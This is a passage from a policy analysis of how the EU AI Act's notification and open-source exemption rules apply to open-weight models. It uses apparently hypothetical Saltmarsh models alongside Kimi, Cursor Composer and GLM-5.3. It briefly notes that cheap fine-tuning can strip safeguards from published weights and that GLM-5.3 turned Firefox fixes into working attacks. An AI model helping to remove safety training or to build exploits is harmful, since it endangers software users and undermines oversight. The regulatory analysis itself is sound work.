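The first is promotion, and the NTIA would recognise the records and evaluations as monitoring. The ban is a restriction, but it applies to who may use a model, so it can still work after publication. A federal agency could stop its contractors from running GLM-5.3, but the ban would not stop a criminal who has downloaded it.

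## How the duties apply to open-weight models

The AI Act exempts open-source developers from some of its rules, but not from notification. A company that plans to publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission on the same terms as a company that will keep the weights on its own servers.

### What open-source developers can skip

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) release providers of free and open-source models from three duties:

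- writing technical documentation for the AI Office, which would cover the training process, test results and computing resources
- writing documentation for companies that build the model into their own products
- appointing an authorised representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere

These providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The European Commission reasons in its guidelines that an open release makes a model fairly transparent but reveals little about the training data or how the developer handled copyright.

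The three exemptions end when a model enters the systemic-risk class. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still described this limit in July 2026, after the EU had amended other parts of the Act. Saltmarsh's Plover, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and due for open-weight release on 1 September, therefore gets no exemption.

Most open-source projects are far below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open-source models that use at most about 32 billion parameters per token. By the 6 × P × D formula, a model of that size would have to train on about 52 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

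The exemptions make it harder to check a model just below the threshold. If a developer estimates that it trained its open-source model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, it doesn't have to give notice or keep the documentation that would support the estimate. The AI Office could still request the information, but it would need some reason to ask.

Some of the extra duties for models above the threshold fit open weights poorly. Saltmarsh has to protect Plover's weights from theft until it publishes them on 1 September. After that it can't see how people use their copies, so it will learn of incidents mostly from victims and the press. To be useful, its testing and risk reduction have to happen before release.

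### Which licences count as open source

To qualify for the exemptions, a provider must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and may not charge for any of this. The provider must also publish the model's architecture and explain its capabilities, its limitations and how to build it into other software.

| Licence term or practice | Can the provider keep the exemptions? |
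|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer | Yes |
| Modified versions must carry the same licence | Yes |
| A proportionate ban on uses that seriously endanger the public | Yes |
| Identity checks that do not discriminate by country of origin | Yes |
| Optional paid support | Yes |
| Research use only | No |
| An extra licence above a certain number of users | No |
| Free for academics, paid for companies | No |
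| Available only on the provider's own website, with paid advertising | No |

Two licences from the Chinese company Moonshot fall on different sides of this line. The licence for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, required very large commercial products to display the model's name. This is a form of attribution, so the licence probably passes, although the Commission might object that the requirement applies only above a certain size.

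Under the Kimi K3 licence, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over twelve months (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The Commission lists separate commercial licences among the terms that disqualify a model, so Moonshot could not claim the exemptions for K3 even if the model were below the threshold. Willison notes that Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" and avoids the term "open source".

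### When a modifier becomes the provider

Many people download open weights to modify them. Treating them all as providers would overwhelm the AI Office with paperwork, but if none of them counted, a company could build a far more capable model on someone else's weights without ever telling the Commission.

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a change meets this test if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Plover was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so its threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Someone who fine-tunes Plover with 10^23 FLOP uses a hundredth of that and does not have to give notice.

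The answer is the same if the fine-tuning removes Plover's safeguards, which takes very little compute. The Commission holds heavy modifiers responsible because the original provider can't reasonably foresee what such large changes will do. Saltmarsh can easily foresee that somebody will strip the safeguards from published weights, so it should assess Plover's risks on that assumption. The duty also seems better placed with Saltmarsh because it can run proper tests, which an anonymous hobbyist probably can't. The one-third rule is only indicative, however, and the Commission could depart from it on the ground that a model's systemic risk changes when it stops refusing to help with cyberattacks.

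If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the cutoff is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it isn't. Each figure is a third of the relevant legal threshold.

A modifier that exceeds the modification threshold when changing a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission that the result is a new systemic-risk model. If the original was not a systemic-risk model, the modifier adds the compute used to train it to the compute used for the modification, and must notify the Commission if the total exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

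#### Cursor's Composer models

The coding tool Cursor looks like a real case. Cursor confirms that it built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. For Composer 2, it continued pre-training the model on a lot of code, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Rush describes both stages in *A technical report on Composer 2*.

Cursor did not say at first that it had built its new coding model on Kimi. Moonshot's staff found out by examining the model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). A Cursor employee then said that roughly a quarter of the pre-training came from the base model. If so, Cursor had done about three times as much training as the original developer, far above the one-third threshold.

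Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, went further still. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reports a chart from Cursor that attributes 85% of the compute to Cursor's own training and 7.5% each to Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. The size of K2's share can be estimated, because the Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 1.55 × 10^13 ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

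If that is 7.5% of the total, training Composer 2.5 took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the EU threshold. Training Kimi K2.5 took only about 6 × 10^24. On these figures, Moonshot did not have to give notice for K2.5, but Cursor probably had to for Composer 2.5, assuming it offers the model in the EU.

The estimate is rough because Cursor may not count compute the way the Commission does. Cursor could also argue that a coding model is too narrow to be general-purpose, but the Commission counts code as text, and a model that can plan and carry out long programming jobs is hard to compare with one that only transcribes speech. Neither Cursor nor the Commission appears to have said whether Cursor filed a notice.

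The Commission wrote in July 2025 that few modifications would meet its criterion at that time, but one by Cursor seems to have met it by March 2026.

### What officials can do before the weights are out

Saltmarsh's notice for Plover arrives in February, a month before training starts, so there is nothing to test yet. The notice need not mention whether Saltmarsh intends to publish the weights, but officials can find out and start looking for testers. They can also ask for changes to the training, and the Commission's guidelines encourage providers to cooperate informally with the AI Office at this stage. For example, Saltmarsh might agree to leave detailed papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data. This could well protect an open-weight model better than teaching it to refuse dangerous questions, because a downloader can easily train the refusals away but would have to find the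 missing papers and train the model on them. After training ends in June, making this change would mean repeating much of the work.

From July, officials could test the finished model if Saltmarsh agrees or the Commission uses its power to evaluate models. They should test it both with and without its safeguards, since some people will remove them.

If the tests show that Plover can break into hospital software, officials can warn the software's maker, but hospitals must have the fix installed before the weights are released. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes into working attacks for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. A hospital patch published on 31 August could therefore do harm on 1 September by showing attackers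 where the flaw is just as they get a model that can exploit it.

Officials can also ask Saltmarsh to delay publication, give the weights to selected defenders first, or offer Plover only through its own servers for a few weeks. If testers found a problem during those weeks, Saltmarsh could still switch the model off.

Once a model's weights are published, a recall order cannot retrieve the copies. Willison reported that the online marketplace OpenRouter was offering Kimi K3 from seven providers on 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot released its weights. A recall could still remove the official download page and deter law-abiding companies, but it would do little about the people a government worries about most.

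#### How much time each scheme gives

Saltmarsh's Godwit, which takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, is large enough to use as an example for comparing the schemes. Suppose Saltmarsh decides on 1 May to train it, finishes training on 31 August, and publishes the weights on 1 November without releasing the model to partners first.

| Scheme | When officials first hear | Days before publication |
|---|---|---|
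| AI Act | By 15 May | At least 170 |
| BIS draft rule, never in force | By 15 July | At least 109 |
| Executive Order 14409, under the current framework | No review, because the framework excludes open models | None |
| Executive Order 14409, if extended to open models | 2 October, if Saltmarsh offers the full 30 days | 30 |

The AI Act gives officials by far the longest warning, 170 days, but a finished model exists for only 62 of those days. Notification by Saltmarsh alone does not let officials block the release of the weights under any of the schemes.

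Article 52 also ties the duty to the model, not to the decision to publish its weights. Saltmarsh could notify the Commission of Godwit, sell access to it for a year and then publish the weights without sending a second notice. An authority worried about irreversible releases might find that second notice more useful than the first.

### Open-weight releases in 2025 and 2026

There is little public information about actual releases. Developers often publish the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens. Without the Commission's list of systemic-risk models, a company may also have filed a notice without the public knowing.

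| Model and developer | Weights published | Estimated training compute | Over 10^25 FLOP? | Public evidence of notice or early access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, China) | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | No | None |
| Grok-2 (xAI, US) | August 2025 | 3.0 × 10^25 | Yes | No notice; xAI had sold access since 2024 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, China) | Early 2026 | About 6 × 10^24 | Probably not | None |
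| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek, China) | 2026 | Crosses at 34 trillion tokens | Unclear | None |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, China) | 27 July 2026 | Crosses at 16 trillion tokens | Probably | No notice; online service 11 days earlier |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, China) | August 2026 | Unknown | Unclear | No notice; security partners had two weeks |

The figure for Grok-2 comes from Epoch AI. The others use the 6 × P × D formula, Cursor's chart, or both, and leave out some later training.

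xAI published Grok-2's weights about three weeks after the AI Act's notification duty took effect. Because the model was already on the market, xAI has until August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its life, so publishing the weights did not start a new deadline.

#### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI does not appear to have published how many tokens it used to train Kimi K3. Its *Kimi K3* page gives 104 billion active parameters, so pre-training alone would pass the threshold at about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot used 15.5 trillion for the much smaller K2. Epoch AI found in 2025 that developers of open-weight models were using more and more data per parameter, so Moonshot is unlikely to have used much less for K3.

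The later training might not determine whether K3 crosses the compute threshold. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teacher models and distilled them into one. The Commission does not count the training of parent models in distillation, so much of that compute could be excluded from K3's total. K3 is still probably over the threshold, and if Moonshot knew it would be when it planned the training, its notice was due well before the launch.

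Moonshot AI's launch post of 16 July, *Kimi K3* (2026), gave the public eleven days' notice of the weights' release. On 22 July the US government accused the company of copying an Anthropic model through distillation and using banned Nvidia chips, according to a summary in the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). Moonshot still released the weights on schedule.

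#### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 may show a more basic problem with compute thresholds, which are bad at detecting gains in training efficiency. The model's hacking skills have drawn attention, but nobody outside Z.ai seems to know whether it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has far less compute than the American leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in one year than Zhipu and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined. Companies with less compute try to get more out of each operation.

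If GLM-5.3 is under the threshold, Z.ai did not have to notify the Commission about it, even though it was one of the most worrying open-weight releases of 2026. Z.ai chose to give security partners two weeks with the model.

### Developers outside the EU and the US

In July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all open-weight models from Chinese companies, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). A notification scheme that did not cover Chinese developers would therefore miss much of the open-weight market.

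The AI Act formally covers open-weight models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer places a model on the EU market when it uploads the weights to a public repository from which people in the EU can download them. The developer, not the hosting site, is the provider.

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before the release, unless the open-source exemption applies. The representative checks that the provider has written its technical documentation and met its other duties, and keeps a copy of the documentation for the AI Office (Springlex's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*). If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Officials therefore have someone in the EU to question, and a resignation alerts them early to a possible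 breach.

A developer could try to avoid these duties by excluding the EU in its licence. The Commission accepts a clear exclusion, but the licence would then no longer count as open source. The exclusion also would not stop people in the EU from downloading the model, so it could reach the EU without the Commission being notified.

Enforcement is the weak point of these duties. The Commission can fine a laboratory in Beijing, but it would struggle to collect if the company has no assets in Europe. Exclusion from the EU market would hurt Moonshot, which sells access to its models, much more than a group that only uploads free weights. The American schemes offer even less leverage over foreign laboratories.

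The Commission does not appear to have said whether any Chinese developer has notified it of a model or appointed a representative.
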